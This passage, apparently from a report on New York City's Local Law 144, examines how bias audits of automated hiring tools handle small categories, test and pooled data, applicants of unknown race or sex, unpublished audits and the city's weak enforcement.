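The ratio for Native American women is the only one in the table below 0.8, so an auditor who used the exception could publish a table in which every ratio passed the four-fifths rule. Leaving these ratios out is statistically defensible, because their intervals show that none of them is informative. The rules require the summary to justify each exclusion and to give the category's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader could still calculate the missing ratio.

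A percentage is a poor guide to whether there is enough data, though. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, the auditor may leave out a category of 1,900 people because it is below 2%, although by Hoeffding's inequality that is enough people to estimate the selection rate to within about 3 points. The city's other sample table, for a tool that scores "culture fit", has only 168 applicants. A category of four people makes up 2.4% of them, so the auditor has to publish its ratio. Pacific Islander men, one such category, have a scoring rate of 75%, tied for the highest in the table. If one more of the four had scored low, the rate would have been 50%.

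The exception would also let an auditor leave out most cells in a larger intersectional audit. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 cells, and at most 50 of them can each hold 2% or more of the population, so the auditor could exclude at least 974.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Nearly all the audits covered only the categories the law requires. Auditors frequently left out ratios for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, categories that often had very few applicants or none.

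Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. Real disparities could explain this pattern, but so could chance, since smaller categories produce more low ratios by chance. The paper doesn't test which explanation is right. Its public dataset includes the number of applicants in each category where the audits reported it, so other researchers could calculate confidence intervals.

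The ratios weren't always comparable. Under the city's definition, no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Most of these came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, which combined data in a way that sometimes made the comparison group different from the one with the highest selection rate. Another audit apparently chose its comparison group only from categories with more than a 2% share of the data, so a smaller category with a higher selection rate got a ratio above 1.

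Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, which come from real applicants. Another 16% used test data, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the source for the remaining 9%. The city sets no standards for test data, which it allows when there are too few real applicants. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Such data remove the sample size problem, but the results may be unrelated to how the tool treats people.

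Employers can also pool their historical data with data from other companies that use the same tool, even for different kinds of jobs. Pooling enlarges small categories but assumes that the tool has similar effects everywhere, an assumption similar to the one behind statistical models that borrow information across subgroups. Suppose one employer selects 50% of men and 25% of women, an impact ratio of 0.5 for women, and supplies 5% of the pooled data. If the other employers select 50% of both, the pooled ratio is 0.98. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that four employers' audits of tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same underlying analyses.

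### Applicants who don't state their race or sex

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. In several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Auditors must leave these applicants out of the calculation and report how many there were. The city doesn't let auditors use software to infer anyone's race or sex.

To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues supposed that all x people with missing information belonged to one group. If the tool selected s of the group's n known members, its true selection rate is then between

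s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

The city's sample table leaves out 250 people. In the extreme case where all of them were Native American, the impact ratio of 0.85 could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78, a much wider range than the confidence interval. If the 250 had the same racial mix as everyone else, only about four would be Native American and the range would be 0.77 to 0.95, so even four people could move the ratio below 0.8.

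Across the published audits, 70% of impact ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that the milder assumption holds in practice, because people who withhold their race may differ from those who state it. Data on more applicants would narrow the confidence intervals but not these ranges of possible impact ratios, unless a larger share of applicants answered the demographic questions.

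### Audits that nobody publishes

Most employers haven't posted an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), students checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. Later, Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean either a violation or a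 tool outside the law's scope.

The employers that do publish audits are unlikely to be typical, because one that gets a poor result can stop using the tool or reconsider whether the law applies. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that about half of audits had a ratio below 0.8, which is compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios were low and each audit had 23 independent ratios, 61% of audits would include at least one low ratio. Because of the selection in which audits are published, neither figure measures how often hiring tools in general disadvantage a group.

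Selective publication also limits what the audits show about feasibility. They show that auditors can calculate up to 23 ratios from large vendors' data, but not how many employers tried and had too few applicants, or how accurate the published ratios are. Almost no auditor went beyond sex and race, so the audits don't test whether auditing ten attributes would work.

### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review judged enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

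Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have posted audits. The comparison therefore reveals nothing about employers that posted none. The potential violations concerned data and methods as well as the auditors' independence and the way companies posted their results. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate why it received so few. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts these audits.)

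The department has since gained more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement and a new division for research and data analysis. The firm expects closer scrutiny of algorithmic decision-making and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

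Federal changes could affect the standards that the city borrowed. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind parts of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, with final action projected for November 2026. That wouldn't change the Local Law 144 calculation, which has no pass mark. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) also proposed abolishing the EEO-1 report, which could affect the audits more directly. The city's law defines its categories as those that employers must report on that form, so if the EEOC adopts the proposal, the definition will refer to a requirement that no longer exists.
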